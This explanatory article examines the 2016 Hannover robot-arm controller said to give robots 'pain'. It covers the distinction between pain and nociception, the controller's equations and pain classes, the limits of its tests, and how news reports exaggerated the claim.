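# The 2016 Hannover robot reported to "feel pain"

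## What was presented in 2016, and how pain differs from nociception

In May 2016, two engineers from Leibniz University Hannover in Germany, Johannes Kuehn and Sami Haddadin, presented a controller that makes a robot arm pull back from contacts that could damage it. Their paper, *An Artificial Robot Nervous System To Teach Robots How To Feel Pain* (2016), was presented at the International Conference on Robotics and Automation (ICRA) in Stockholm. It used the term "robot pain" for the controller's interpretation of its touch signals, and news reports soon announced that robots were learning to feel pain. In pain research, however, "pain" means something felt, and a body can detect a harmful stimulus and recoil from it without feeling anything.

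*IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters* received the manuscript at the end of August 2015, accepted it on 29 January 2016, and printed it in the January 2017 issue, which is why some later works cite the eight-page paper as Kuehn and Haddadin (2017). Haddadin was a professor at Hannover and directed its Institute of Automatic Control, where Kuehn also worked. Haddadin was already known for his work on the safety of people near robots. In the Helmholtz interview *My colleague, the machine*, he described an algorithm meant to let a robot learn that humans are fragile and can be injured, a concern similar to the one the 2016 paper applied to the robot itself.

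### Why a robot should protect itself

Robots that share a workspace with people will sometimes touch them, and by 2016 engineers had done much to make such contact harmless to the person, with results that had reached international standards. Kuehn and Haddadin wrote that a systematic approach to protecting the robot itself was still missing. They wanted a robot that could detect an unforeseen contact, rate the damage it might do, and respond accordingly. The usual reaction was much simpler. Haddadin, who had since moved to the Technical University of Munich (TUM), said in TUM's 2021 interview *Why robots need reflexes* that robots just stop and wait for a person to do something. That can be sensible after a collision, but a robot that stops with its hand on a hot stove will be badly damaged.

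Kuehn argued for borrowing from pain in *Researchers Teaching Robots to Feel and React to Pain*, Ackerman's report from Stockholm for *IEEE Spectrum*. "Pain is a system that protects us," he told Ackerman, adding that people who cannot feel it injure themselves far more often. He also argued that a robot that protects itself protects its co-workers, since undetected damage can cause an accident. This is plausible, though the paper has no accident figures to support it. The paper also suggests a more direct benefit, that better reflexes may make a collision less harmful to the person involved. But an arm that jerks backwards can hit someone behind it, so the benefit depends on where the arm goes.

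The people Kuehn had in mind have congenital insensitivity to pain, a genetic condition. The *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain Overview* in GeneReviews, a clinical reference work, estimates that it affects one person in a million. Small children with the condition bite off their fingertips or the tip of the tongue. Older patients have painless fractures, and nearly all of them develop badly damaged joints. Sharkey (2024) explains in *Could a robot feel pain?* that the injuries get worse because these people do not guard the injured part or keep it still.

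The example is limited as an argument for pain in particular, because patients with the condition lack both the feeling of pain and the detection of damage, so their injuries cannot show which of the two normally protects people. All known causes of the condition affect the nociceptors, the sensory nerve cells that respond to harmful stimuli, which either do not work or never develop properly. This limitation hardly matters for Kuehn's purpose, since he and Haddadin set out to build detection followed by a suitable movement.

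### Pain and nociception

Since 2020, the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) has defined pain as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience associated with ...". The important word is "experience". According to one of the definition's six accompanying notes, "Pain and nociception are different phenomena", and nobody can infer pain "solely from activity in sensory neurons".

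Raja, Carr and colleagues (2020), in *The Revised IASP definition of pain*, describe how a task force of fourteen arrived at this wording. An early draft of the note held that pain "cannot be reduced to activity in sensory pathways". Critics pointed to brain imaging studies in which patterns of activity predicted pain over and above the nociceptive input, and the task force settled on the narrower claim about sensory neurons. So the note leaves open whether good enough measurements of a whole brain could reveal pain. It rules out inferring pain from the receptors alone, and the Hannover controller's "robot pain" begins with simulated receptors.

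The distinction between pain and nociception predates the 2020 revision. When Kuehn and Haddadin wrote in 2016, the definition in force dated from 1979, and its note already stated that activity in the nociceptors "is not pain, which is always a psychological state". The main change in 2020 was to drop the phrase "described in terms of such damage", which had seemed to require a sufferer who can talk. A note to the new definition adds that an inability to communicate does not exclude pain in a human or a non-human animal, though neither version mentions machines.

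Cohen, Weisman and Quintner criticize the definition in *Paradoxes weaken the International Association for the Study of Pain definition of pain*. They object that it requires a connection with tissue damage and then allows pain without one. This objection does not support the idea that a signal from a receptor is already pain.

The same association defines nociception separately, as "the neural process of encoding noxious stimuli", quoted in *Nociception versus Pain*, a teaching page of the University of California, San Francisco. A noxious stimulus is one that damages tissue or threatens to, and encoding means turning it into nerve signals. Blood pressure may rise or a limb may withdraw in response, but "pain sensation is not necessarily implied". Taken strictly, the word "neural" excludes machines from nociception too. Roboticists use the term more loosely, for detecting and signalling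 stimuli that damage or could damage the body. Babayeva, Rustler and Hoffmann (2026), in *Design and Human Evaluation of Tactile Withdrawal Reflexes for a Skin-Covered Robot Arm*, call their system "artificial nociception" and say that they do not mean subjective pain.

Pain and nociception can each occur without the other. A stroke can leave a patient with pain that arises in the central nervous system, without any nociception. People who have lost a leg may also feel pain in the missing foot, but this is a less clear example because severed nerves in the stump may still be sending signals. Conversely, a patient under general anaesthesia may respond to a surgical incision with a faster heartbeat and higher blood pressure, which UCSF classes as nociception and not pain.

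The most famous case is the wounded soldiers of the Second World War. The historian Joanna Bourke recounts in her lecture *What Is Pain?* that Henry Beecher, an American army doctor on the Venafro and Cassino fronts in Italy, found that many badly wounded men did not complain of serious pain, including a significant number with abdominal wounds. Bourke's *Pain Sensitivity* explains that Beecher ruled out lower sensitivity to pain because the same patients protested as loudly as anyone at a clumsily placed needle. He attributed the difference to the strong emotions of combat and to what a wound meant. He reasoned that a wound promised a soldier the safety of a hospital, whereas for a civilian in a car accident it was the beginning of a disaster.

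Beecher relied on the soldiers' own reports and had no recordings from their nerves. Acute stress can dampen pain signalling, an effect Sharkey also reports in animals, such as a deer that runs off with the herd after being shot. The soldiers' nociceptive signals may therefore have been weaker than usual. Their case proves that injury does not always cause pain, but the withdrawal reflex is better evidence that nociception can occur without pain.

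### The human withdrawal reflex

When a hand touches a hot stove, nociceptors in the skin send signals along thin nerve fibres, the faster A-delta fibres and the slower C fibres, to the dorsal horn at the back of the spinal cord. University of Oregon's *Spinal Reflexes* explains that interneurons, which are short connecting cells, lie between the incoming and outgoing fibres. They pass the signal to motor neurons at the front of the cord. The muscles that bend the arm then contract, the muscles that straighten it relax, and the hand pulls away. This circuit does not need the cerebral cortex. The feeling of pain depends on other fibres, which carry the signal up through the brainstem and thalamus to the cortex.

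Kuehn and Haddadin put these events in a different order. In their introduction, the signal travels to the cortex, where pain arises and "may cause appropriate movements", which they call pain-reflexes. That does not fit the spinal reflex, which can occur without pain triggering it. The error matters little to the engineering, because they then separate the emotional experience of pain from the nociceptive signals that may lead to it, and write that they "focus on the latter". In the TUM interview, Haddadin more bluntly called artificial pain "nothing more than a technical signal".

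People with spinal cord injuries can show withdrawal reflexes without feeling pain. In *Noxious radiant heat evokes bi-component nociceptive withdrawal reflexes in spinal cord injured humans*, Franz, Heutehaus and colleagues (2023) aimed series of sixty very short pulses of laser heat at the foot and lower leg and recorded the activity of two leg muscles. They tested 15 people with injured spinal cords and 12 without. Depending on the site, 70 to 77 per cent of the injured group showed withdrawal reflexes. Six of the fifteen had complete injuries, and none of those six reported any pain from the laser, so at least some of the people who showed reflexes must have done so without feeling pain. Across the injured group, how strongly people felt pain was unrelated to how often their muscles responded.

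Unlike the injured group, who had reflexes without pain, the uninjured group felt some pain but had hardly any reflexes. They rated the laser pulses at about 15 on a scale from 0 to 100, and their muscles responded to fewer than one pulse in twenty. That low response rate is no surprise, because the researchers had chosen laser energies that rarely trigger a reflex in healthy people. The groups were also small.

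In healthy people the two usually go together. According to the review *Assessing signs of central sensitization*, the later part of the leg reflex begins at about the same stimulus strength as reported pain, so some researchers have used the reflex as an objective measure of pain. *Experimental nerve block study on painful withdrawal reflex responses in humans* notes that several later studies found the relation less consistent. The pairing helps explain why people who see an arm snatched away from a hot cup assume that it hurt.

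The reflex also varies with posture and with the place and strength of the stimulus, and the brain helps shape it. In the injured group studied by Franz and colleagues, muscles that pull the foot in opposite directions contracted together, which is a poor way to move a foot out of danger. This probably happened because the brain's control was missing. Kuehn and Haddadin later studied how the reflex is shaped, with colleagues at Imperial College London. They slapped volunteers on the hand while an obstacle stood behind the elbow, and found that people withdrew differently if they expected the obstacle to hurt as well.

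### Robot reflexes before 2016, and the arm as a spring

Earlier robots had also withdrawn from contact. The earliest example Kuehn and Haddadin cite is from 1996, when Matthew Williamson built arm movements for the humanoid robot Cog by adding together a few stored postures, which let him imitate a withdrawal. Yigit and colleagues (2004) overlaid movement patterns on a seven-jointed arm and used a force sensor as the trigger. They had an artificial neuron for each type of reflex, but Kuehn and Haddadin considered this a switching strategy with little resemblance to a human nervous system. Dahl and Paraschos (2012) recorded people pulling their arms back, worked out a relation between force and distance, and gave their robot an elastic tissue that triggered the reflex and cushioned the impact. From 2006, De Luca, Haddadin and colleagues used an arm without skin that detected collisions from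 internal measurements and then reacted. Ackerman also mentions a controller by Torsten Kroeger and colleagues that steered an arm away from people, protecting the arm only as a by-product.

Most of the early designs relied on a single sensor that set off a prepared movement. The Hannover researchers proposed combining several properties of a contact, such as its depth and speed, into graded levels of "robot pain" that would change how the whole arm behaves. Their claim that this was new rests on their own survey of the field, though ten years later Babayeva and colleagues still name the Hannover system first among those that link touch to reflex.

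To change an arm's behaviour by degrees, Kuehn and Haddadin used impedance control. An ordinary position controller drives each joint to a commanded angle and pushes hard against anything in the way. Under impedance control the motors imitate a spring with a damper. For a single joint the rule is roughly

torque = K × (rest angle − actual angle) − D × speed + G

where K is the stiffness of the imaginary spring, D is the damping that slows the motion, and G is the torque that holds up the arm's own weight. The default stiffness in the Hannover arm experiments was 500 newton metres per radian. Someone who pushes such a joint 0.02 radians off its rest angle, a little over one degree, meets a resistance of 10 newton metres, about what it takes to hold a one-kilogram weight at the end of a metre-long rod.

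The spring is simulated in software, so the controller can change its properties while the arm is moving. A higher K makes the arm harder to push aside. A new rest angle makes the spring pull the joint towards a different position, and the arm withdraws if that position is away from the contact. The controller can also add a separate torque for an extra push.

With K set to zero and no further torque added, the motors only carry the arm's weight, which is called gravity compensation. A person can then push the arm anywhere with little effort and it will stay there. If some damping is left in, the arm moves as if through thick oil and soon stops. It no longer presses against anything, but it also cannot resume work by itself, and Kuehn and Haddadin reserved this mode for contacts they classed as severe.

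## How the controller computes "robot pain", and what the tests showed

Kuehn and Haddadin define robot pain as "the interpretation of spike trains generated by the aRNs involving contextual information". An aRN is an artificial robot neuron, a simulated touch receptor, and a spike train is the series of on-off pulses it produces when pressed. "Robot pain" is therefore a classification of touch signals. The definition does not refer to feeling, because they limited the paper to nociceptive signals and left out the emotional experience of pain. They do not explain what the contextual information is. The closest thing in the controller is a stored record of the previous pain class, which affects how the arm recovers.

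The whole chain, called an artificial robot nervous system (aRNS), starts with a modelled skin full of neurons. An interpretation step uses their signals to assign each contact to one of four pain classes. A control law then turns the class and the signals into motor torques.

### From a dent to a count of neurons

The skin exists only in software. Its three layers are 2, 4 and 14 millimetres thick, roughly the proportions of human skin. Kuehn and Haddadin gave it the elasticity of soft polystyrene, which they thought might suit a physical version. The layers contain simulated neurons, with a density that rises from 10 per cubic centimetre at the top to 11 at the bottom.

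Each neuron is idle until a contact stimulates it. It then fires, switching its output from 0 to 1 for one step of the controller's clock, and rests at 0 for the next step, during which no stimulus can make it fire. If the contact is still there after the rest, the neuron fires again, and if not it goes back to idle. A neuron under steady pressure therefore fires on every other step. Human receptors fire more often when the stimulus is stronger, but the timing of these artificial neurons is fixed, so a harder contact registers only as more neurons firing.

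That number depends on the size of the dent. The model treats the affected tissue as a cylinder, because compressed tissue also pushes on neurons beside the object. For an object of radius R pressed to a depth δ in the top layer, equations 1 and 2 of the paper give

active neurons = density × π × δ × (2Rδ − δ²)

where the bracket is the square of the cylinder's radius. Take an object with a radius of 0.1 metres and a density of 10 million neurons per cubic metre. For a dent of 1 millimetre the bracket comes to 0.000199 square metres and the cylinder to about 0.63 cubic centimetres, which contains 6.25 neurons, or about 6. For a dent of 2 millimetres the bracket is 0.000396 and the count is 24.9, or about 25. Doubling the depth roughly quadruples the signal.

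Kuehn and Haddadin write that the number of activated neurons rises faster once the object reaches the next layer. The printed formula gives a different result because it measures depth from the top of each layer, so each new cylinder starts from zero. Under this formula, a 3-millimetre dent activates about 31 neurons. The third millimetre adds fewer than 7 of these, compared with almost 19 for the second. This may be only an error in the write-up, and it affects only dents deeper than 2 millimetres.

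The controller works with four signals:

- **Depth** is the count just described.
- **Speed** is the rate at which that count changes.
- **Stress** is a similar count taken to about twice the depth of the dent, since pressure also reaches the tissue underneath.
- **Repetition** grows while an object pushes in and fades after it starts to withdraw, so several blows in quick succession drive it up.

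Kuehn and Haddadin chose depth, stress and repetition as inputs based on research on human pain. For depth, they relied on a study of how much it hurts to prick the skin for a blood sample. They added speed themselves because a fast penetration is obviously dangerous, and they expected a suitable sensor to become available later.

They present the aRNS as a way to unify different kinds of sensation, but all four signals in the simulated skin come from one quantity, the depth of the dent over time. The simulation therefore provides little evidence of how well the scheme would combine independent measurements of the same contact.

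### The four pain classes

Three thresholds separate the four classes. The controller uses only one of its four signals, the stress signal, to determine when to move up a class. The class names simplify the verbal rating scale, on which patients describe in words how strong their pain is.

| Pain class | Type of contact | Reaction | Return to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pain | None, or a soft touch | Hold the position and push back against the disturbance | The task continues |
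| Light | May harm the robot or prevent it from doing its task | Retract smoothly | After the contact ends |
| Moderate | Strong collision | Retract quickly and further | After the contact ends, but more slowly |
| Severe | May damage the robot | Abort the task and go passive | Only with human help |

Kuehn and Haddadin write that the robot "feels" uncomfortable in the light class and "feels" moderate pain in the moderate class, with the verb in quotation marks both times. In the controller, each of these phrases corresponds to a set of numbers that fixes how far and how fast the arm moves. After moderate pain, the controller must recover fully to the "no pain" state before it can enter the light class, even if further contacts occur in the meantime.

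In the severe class, the arm switches to gravity compensation with some damping and goes limp instead of pulling away. This is meant to avoid making existing damage worse, and a limp arm is also less dangerous to people nearby. But the arm stays limp until a person intervenes, which is similar to the stop-and-wait behaviour that Haddadin criticised in the TUM interview.

A limp arm can be safer than a locked one. *Sub-Millisecond Reflexes for Continuous Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Škerlj and Haddadin, 2026) notes that an emergency stop that locks the brakes can leave a person clamped against something. One of the five reflexes in the newer system it describes is pure gravity compensation, chosen to remove that clamping force. A person still has to restart the robot, but a push of more than 10 newtons is now enough.

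### How the signals move the arm

The controller turns the four signals into movement through equation 15, an extended version of the spring-and-damper rule for impedance control:

τd = Kd(s) × (qd(s) − q) + D(q) × q̇ + τff(s) + τG(q)

The symbols have these meanings:

- τd is the torque that the motors should produce, with one value for each joint.
- s is the list of four contact signals. Where it follows another symbol in brackets, the signals change that quantity.
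- q is the actual angle of each joint, and q̇ is its speed.
- Kd is the stiffness of the imaginary springs, and qd is their rest position.
- D is the damping, which varies with the arm's posture.
- τff is the added torque, which gives the arm an extra push.
- τG is the torque that holds up the arm's own weight.

The published equation has a plus sign in front of the damping term. As written, the term would speed up a moving joint, so Kuehn and Haddadin must have meant a minus sign.

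The controller multiplies the stress signal by a gain, a fixed number that sets how strongly the arm responds, and uses the result as the speed at which the rest position moves away from the contact. A harder press therefore moves the rest position faster, and it keeps moving until the contact ends. The controller also needs the direction of the collision, which Kuehn and Haddadin assumed other sensors would provide. After the contact ends, the rest position gradually returns to where it was.

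Repeated blows raise the stiffness, up to a fixed limit. A stiffer spring pulls the joint to its new rest position sooner, which was meant to speed up the response to several blows in quick succession. However, the extra stiffness does not fit well with the paper's goal of making collisions gentler for people, since someone who bumps into the arm several times will meet more resistance each time.

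The added torque depends on depth and speed, and each can contribute at most half of the maximum. In one simulation the maximum force was 100 newtons, so an object that had stopped at the maximum depth would trigger a push of 50 newtons. In the "no pain" class, the added torque instead builds up against a gentle push so that the arm can hold its position and keep working.

### The simulations

Kuehn and Haddadin first tested the control law on a simulated 4.5-kilogram robot that could move only along a line. An object of the same mass struck it at 0.5 metres per second. The robot's task was to stay in place, held by a spring with a stiffness of 5,000 newtons per metre.

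They then varied the settings. Increasing the gain for the stress signal moved the rest position further back, while changing the recovery setting affected only how long the robot took to return. Repeated blows raised the stiffness by 10 per cent, to its ceiling of 5,500 newtons per metre. They also ran three collisions in a row to separate the two sources of added torque, one with only the depth signal active, one with only the speed signal, and one with both.

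The results confirm that the equations behave as intended and give an engineer some idea of how to tune them. They are not evidence that the reflex protects the robot, because the graphs plot the controller's own signals and settings, and none compares the force of an impact with and without the reflex.

### The finger and the hot cup

For the physical test, Kuehn and Haddadin mounted a BioTac, a commercial fingertip sensor that measures pressure, vibration and temperature, on the end of a KUKA LWR4+, a lightweight arm with seven joints. The arm held a fixed posture while a person pressed a finger against the sensor. In response to light "pain", the rest position shifted and the stiffness rose slightly. The reaction to moderate "pain" was similar but stronger, with a rest-position gain 1.5 times as large and a recovery setting half as large. When the person pressed repeatedly, the shift and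 the stiffness kept growing until the contact ended. The hardest press made the arm go passive.

The physical system was much simpler than the simulated one. It lacked the layered skin and spiking neurons, the part of the design that most resembles a nervous system. The BioTac's pressure reading replaced the spike signal, and a counter that rose during contact and then decayed stood in for repetition. The controller received no measurement of depth or speed, which are supposed to drive the added torque, and the paper lists no gains for that torque. So the physical test seems to have tried only two of the three adjustments, the rest position and the stiffness.

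A finger was enough to trigger even the severe class. A fingertip poses little threat to an industrial arm, so the thresholds in this test cannot have marked the point where real damage begins. Kuehn and Haddadin do not publish their pressure values.

Heat had a separate pain class, because the sensor registers temperature more slowly than pressure. The controller used the sensor's signal for the change in temperature. The threshold was 1,920 kilobits, a raw sensor value that the paper does not convert into degrees. Someone touched the sensor with a plastic cup of just-boiled water, lightly so as not to set off the pressure reflex. When the signal crossed the threshold, every joint turned by 5 degrees. The arm then waited 4 seconds before it began to return, provided that the reading had stopped getting worse. Kuehn and Haddadin had found by trial that these values got the arm away from the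 cup.

A fixed turn of every joint does not depend on where the heat comes from. It worked for this cup and this posture, but Babayeva and colleagues found a problem with such fixed movements when they compared three withdrawal reflexes on a skin-covered arm. One reflex always turned the same four joints by the same amounts, and in some postures it could move the touched part of the arm towards the contact. The fifteen volunteers still chose it most often as the reflex that felt safest, probably because it was predictable. The reflex that moved the touched part directly away from the contact avoided this problem, and the pressure reflex in the Hannover design follows the same principle.

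In the TUM interview, Haddadin said the robot had withdrawn its arm from hot or sharp objects. The 2016 paper describes the hot cup but no sharp object, so he may have been referring to later work.

### Nothing learned, and little measured

The robot learned nothing, although the title of the 2016 paper uses the word "teach". Kuehn and Haddadin chose the gains and recovery settings by hand, partly to keep the arm inside a set workspace and within KUKA's specifications. The controller keeps no record of a contact except in a counter for repeated touches, which soon fades, so the arm would not learn to avoid a hot cup it had already touched.

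Feng and Zeng (2022), in *A brain-inspired robot pain model based on a spiking neural network*, made a similar objection, calling the Hannover design "only a pain-induced avoidance response and not a human-like pain capacity". Their own model, which they ran on a small humanoid robot called Nao, does learn which sensor readings should follow from the robot's posture and movements, and it treats a mismatch as an injury. If the camera detects a dangerous object at the same moment, the network strengthens the link between that sight and its "pain" neurons, so that later the sight alone can make the robot avoid the object. Feng and Zeng also call the resulting internal state "robot pain", but they mean a prediction error, whereas Kuehn and Haddadin mean a graded contact.

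The more serious gap is in the evidence that the reflex works. Kuehn and Haddadin show one set of curves for each of five cases: light, moderate, severe, repeated and hot. They do not report how many times they ran each test or how quickly the arm reacted. They did not run the same contacts with an ordinary controller, or with one that simply stops, and they did not measure whether the reflex prevented any damage. The physical test shows that the arm can produce the intended movements, but not whether those movements would keep a robot working longer.

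Later experiments came closer to answering it. Škerlj and Haddadin drove an arm into a rigid surface thirty times, at speeds between 0.09 and 0.26 metres per second, and had it switch to gravity compensation once the contact force passed 15 newtons. The arm took an average of 0.122 seconds to relieve the force and never triggered the manufacturer's safety stop. In *ReflexArc*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had a humanoid robot swing its arm down onto a box and compared a withdrawal reflex with the same reflex delayed by 20 milliseconds. The faster reflex lowered the first peak of force from 21.64 to 14.25 newtons (34.1 per cent) and more than halved the total push delivered to the box. However, the comparison did not include a robot with no reflex, and contact force is only an indirect measure of damage.

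Škerlj and Haddadin hold that no feedback controller can reduce a collision's initial force peak, which is over within 10 to 20 milliseconds, and the peaks in their own trials went well above the 15-newton threshold. Wang and colleagues, however, reduced the peak with a reflex that reaches the motors within 10 milliseconds. Padding probably explains much of the difference, since a soft layer can delay the peak by a few tens of milliseconds and give the reflex time to act. The 20-millimetre skin in the Hannover model might have had the same effect on a real arm, but Kuehn and Haddadin had not built it.

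## What news reports said, checked against the paper

*IEEE Spectrum* published Ackerman's report on its website on 24 May 2016, a few days after Kuehn and Haddadin presented their work in Stockholm. Within three days, large news outlets in Britain, the United States, Russia and New Zealand had run the story, and smaller ones followed into June. Most of these reporters seem to have worked from Ackerman's article rather than the paper, so their stories share both its accurate points and its omissions.

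### One interview, many reports

Eight of fourteen other news reports on the Hannover arm repeat Kuehn's remark to Ackerman that pain is "a system that protects us". Among these, the NZ Herald reported that Kuehn made the remark to "a conference of engineers", although Ackerman wrote that Kuehn had told him. The BBC story, which RNZ reprinted as *Robots to be taught how to feel pain* (2016), corrected Kuehn's "evade from" to "move away from".

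A third change affected the meaning. Ackerman had paraphrased Kuehn as saying that robots should feel pain for the same reason that humans should, and then quoted two sentences from him. The Journal's *Robots are now being taught how to feel pain* put the paraphrase inside the quotation marks too. In the sentences Ackerman quoted, Kuehn was talking about people, saying that avoiding the source of pain "helps us not get hurt".

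Reporters also copied Ackerman's quotations from the paper. Kuehn and Haddadin had written "In the second pain class", and Ackerman replaced "second" with "[light]" so that the sentence would make sense by itself. Engadget's *German scientists are training robots to 'feel' pain* and New Rising Media's *Robots Can Now Feel Pain, Thanks to German Scientists* both credit this passage to the conference paper but print it with Ackerman's brackets. Refractor's *No pain no gain* lists *IEEE Spectrum* as its source. In total, at least eleven of the fourteen reports contain material that Ackerman had published first, so the amount of coverage is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. The BBC added a new comment from Fumiya Iida, a roboticist at Cambridge.

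### What "feel pain" meant

Reporters used "feel pain" to mean three things. Some meant that the robot detects harmful contact and reacts to it. Others meant that it has something like pain, without explaining how similar the two are. A few wrote as though the robot actually felt pain. Kuehn and Haddadin built only the detection and the reaction.

Engadget came closest to the paper. Its writer first said that the researchers wanted robots to "feel" pain, then corrected this in the same sentence to "more accurately, to detect and respond to" it. Even that is a little loose, because the arm detects pressure and heat, and pain is not something in the outside world that a sensor can detect. In the final paragraph, the writer goes back to the earlier wording and suggests that "the ability to feel pain" could protect machines in factories.

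*Robots feel pain!* (2016), in the electronics magazine Elektor, has one of the most accurate texts despite its headline, which is one of the most misleading. The article describes pain as "a functional signal" that protects living creatures, gives the three reactions correctly, and includes a caution against overstating the work.

Bolton (2016) took the middle position in the *Independent* article *Robots taught to feel pain by German researchers*. He put "painful" in quotation marks and wrote that robots "might not feel pain in the same way we do". His caution was only that a robot's pain might differ from ours, so a reader could still conclude that the robot feels something.

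New Rising Media, a small blog, ran a headline announcing that robots could now feel pain. Its writer explained that the paper puts "feels" in quotation marks because the arm does not experience pain as living beings do. The writer instead credited the robot with an "intellectual" grasp of pain and wrote that it "understands when something is painful". The controller compares a touch signal with three thresholds and has no such understanding.

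The boldest headline came from NPR, the American public radio network: "For The First Time, A Robot Can Feel Pain". Merrit Kennedy's story ran under it on the websites of local stations, as in WAMC's *AI?* (2016) and Maine Public's *AI?*. The story itself is milder and contradicts the headline by quoting Ackerman's opening line, that one of the most useful things about robots is that they don't feel pain. Kennedy also wrote that the machine "appears to wince", which is a fair description of the video. The full headline begins with a pun on "AI" and a scream, so NPR may not have meant it literally, but anyone who read only the headline would have been misinformed.

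Two other outlets attributed experience to the robot in the text itself. Nature World News (2016) reported that the researchers believed in "letting robots experience pain". An unofficial copy of *Machine Pain* (2016), by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, has the strongest wording of any of these reports: "So what is the use of building a robot that can suffer?" Its answer is about undetected damage, repair costs and accidents, and doesn't depend on the robot suffering.

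Taub's *Robots May Soon Be Able To Feel Pain* (2016), written for the popular science site IFLScience, is mostly humorous. Taub joked that the technology was "breathing life into their cold, unfeeling circuits", but acknowledged that emotional robots were still some way off. His account of the passive mode was still better than those in several more serious outlets. He explained that a very heavy blow has probably already caused mechanical damage, so the designers made the arm go passive to avoid adding to it.

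### Claims that can be checked

Whether a robot "feels" depends partly on what a writer means by the word, but other claims in the reports simply describe the machine.

| Claim | Where it appeared | What Kuehn and Haddadin describe |
|---|---|---|
| A robot can feel pain "for the first time" | NPR, in Maine Public | A new controller for touch signals, with no claim that the robot has feelings |
| Artificial tissue covered the sensor | Bolton | A virtual skin, used only in simulation |
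| The model works "just like human neurons" | Nature World News | Simplified neurons in simulation, and ordinary sensor readings on the real arm |
| Pain helps robots to learn or makes them more intelligent | The BBC, in RNZ, and Quartz | Fixed settings chosen by hand, with no learning |
| The greater the danger, the faster the retreat | NZ Herald | True from light to moderate; in the severe class the arm goes limp |
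| Under light pain, the arm retracts once contact has stopped | Global News | The arm retracts during the contact and returns afterwards |
| Above the tolerance threshold, the robot turns itself off | Sputnik | The motors stay on and hold up the arm's weight |

NPR's "first time" is wrong whether feeling pain means experiencing it or pulling back from harmful contact. Kuehn and Haddadin never claimed that their robot had the experience, and robots had imitated the reaction since the 1990s. Refractor's writer noticed the problem and pointed readers to an earlier robotic dental patient.

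The error about tissue is understandable because Ackerman quoted the phrase "nervous robot-tissue model" while describing a video of a real arm, and did not mention that the tissue was hypothetical. Bolton placed it on the fingertip sensor, New Rising Media described it as embedded in the arm, and Sputnik wrote of "organic-like tissues". The commercial sensor may well have had a soft covering, but Kuehn and Haddadin do not describe one.

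Ackerman himself introduced the comparison with human neurons. He wrote that the model sends repeated spikes once the force passes a threshold. In the paper, human receptors behave this way, but the artificial neurons respond to any contact that reaches them.

The BBC's coverage of learning was partly defensible, because Iida was talking about robots in general when he said that learning "will make them more intelligent". He gave the example of a child who falls over, finds that it hurts and becomes more skilful, and did not say that the Hannover arm could do this. But the BBC ended its story with his remark, and readers could not tell that it did not apply to the arm, which was unable to learn. Quartz's *To make them smarter, researchers are teaching robots to feel pain* wrongly presented intelligence as the point of the whole project. Refractor went further and described the work as an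 adaptation of the "self-learning" by which children become wary of hot surfaces.

The claim about faster retreat is the most serious of these errors because the arm stops retreating altogether under the worst blows. NZ Herald uses the same words that NPR quotes from the *Washington Post*: the more dangerous the threat, "the faster the robot will retract". The claim is also wrong for heat, since the arm made one fixed movement once the reading crossed a threshold. Bolton's example of an arm jammed in machinery has a similar problem. He suggested that a "painful" sensation might make the arm try to free itself, but if the machinery pressed hard enough to count as severe, the arm would go limp and wait for help.

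Quartz, Elektor, Refractor and Nature World News avoided this mistake. They relied on Ackerman, who had quoted the paper's description of the severe class at length, and all four reported the passive mode. Global News' *German researchers are teaching robots to ‘feel pain’ for our protection* left out the passive mode and reversed the order of events in the light class.

News reports also made the light touch with a hot cup sound more dramatic. Sputnik wrote that the cup was "placed in the robot's hand", although the arm had no hand, and Refractor's writer described the robot enduring the cup "until it couldn't stand the heat".

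### Where the overstatement began

In the paper's title, Kuehn and Haddadin called their work a nervous system "To Teach Robots How To Feel Pain", with no quotation marks around "feel". Six of the headlines, including Ackerman's, followed this description by combining some form of "teach" with "feel pain".

The text of the paper is more careful, though not consistently. Kuehn and Haddadin put "feels" in quotation marks, and at one point "painful" as well, but elsewhere they write of potentially painful collisions and painless contacts without quotation marks. The full paper contains a formal definition of robot pain and a sentence limiting the work to nociceptive signals. Ackerman's extracts include neither, only a briefer description of robot pain as "an interpretation of tactile sensation".

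Ackerman opened by stating that robots don't feel pain, but he went on to write that "feeling and reacting to pain" might be a good capability for them, and he invited readers to imagine the arm saying "Ouch!" louder each time. An excerpt reprinted in *EE Journal* suggests that he first wrote only "feeling pain", and that he or an editor later added "and reacting to".

Reporters introduced the remaining changes themselves. The paper says the robot "feels" uncomfortable, with "feels" in quotation marks, but Quartz, Global News and Nature World News all dropped the quotation marks and said it experiences "mild discomfort". That phrase is in neither the paper nor Ackerman's report, so the three probably copied one another or shared some other source. The change matters because experience is what separates pain from nociception. The paper's title describes a system meant to teach robots to feel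 pain, but headlines at NPR, Elektor and New Rising Media said that robots already could. NPR and Sputnik also added the phrases "for the first time" and "a robot that can suffer", which have no basis in the title.

Haddadin gave a much plainer account in an interview that TUM published on 5 May 2021. Asked whether robots would need to learn to feel pain in the same way as humans, he said "No," because human pain is complex and bound up with emotions, and "Robots are tools and not living creatures." He described artificial pain as a technical signal, which is consistent with the 2016 paper, where the emotional side of pain had already been set apart. The interview is good evidence of what the designers meant by the term, but a blunter title in 2016 would have done more to prevent the confusion.

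The two engineers still spoke of pain. In the same interview, Kuehn said it would be "a big advantage" for robots to anticipate pain. He meant that a robot could rate possible collisions by how dangerous they were and plan its movements to avoid them.

### The same words on later robots

In October 2020 the *Daily Star*, a British tabloid, covered a robot skin from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. Smith (2020) wrote only that the robots could "recognise pain" and repair themselves, although the article was titled *New robots with 'mini-brains' will feel pain*. Arindam Basu, one of the lead researchers, put "feel" in quotation marks, as Kuehn and Haddadin had. The abstract of the team's paper, *Self healable neuromorphic memtransistor elements for decentralized sensory signal processing in robotics*, describes artificial nociceptors that trigger an escape reflex in a robotic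 arm, and uses the phrase "pain perception" without quotation marks.

Universities have also written such headlines. The University of Glasgow's *E-skin that can feel pain could create new generation of touch-sensitive robots* (2022) uses the word "pain" without quotation marks in its title, but its first sentence describes a skin that learns from feeling 'pain', in quotation marks.

The most recent reports concern an electronic skin from Hong Kong. City University of Hong Kong's *Prof. YU Xinge’s Research Team Develops Neuromorphic Robotic e-skin* (2025) credits it with "active pain detection", a phrase close to the title of the team's paper, and promises more "empathetic" robots. Two weeks later an Indian news site ran *China creates robot with e-skin that will sense and feel pain* (2026), with a headline ending in "just like humans". BGR's *Can Robots Feel Pain?* followed in February.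 According to its headline, the new skin "Makes It Possible", but the article's second sentence states that robots can't actually feel pain.

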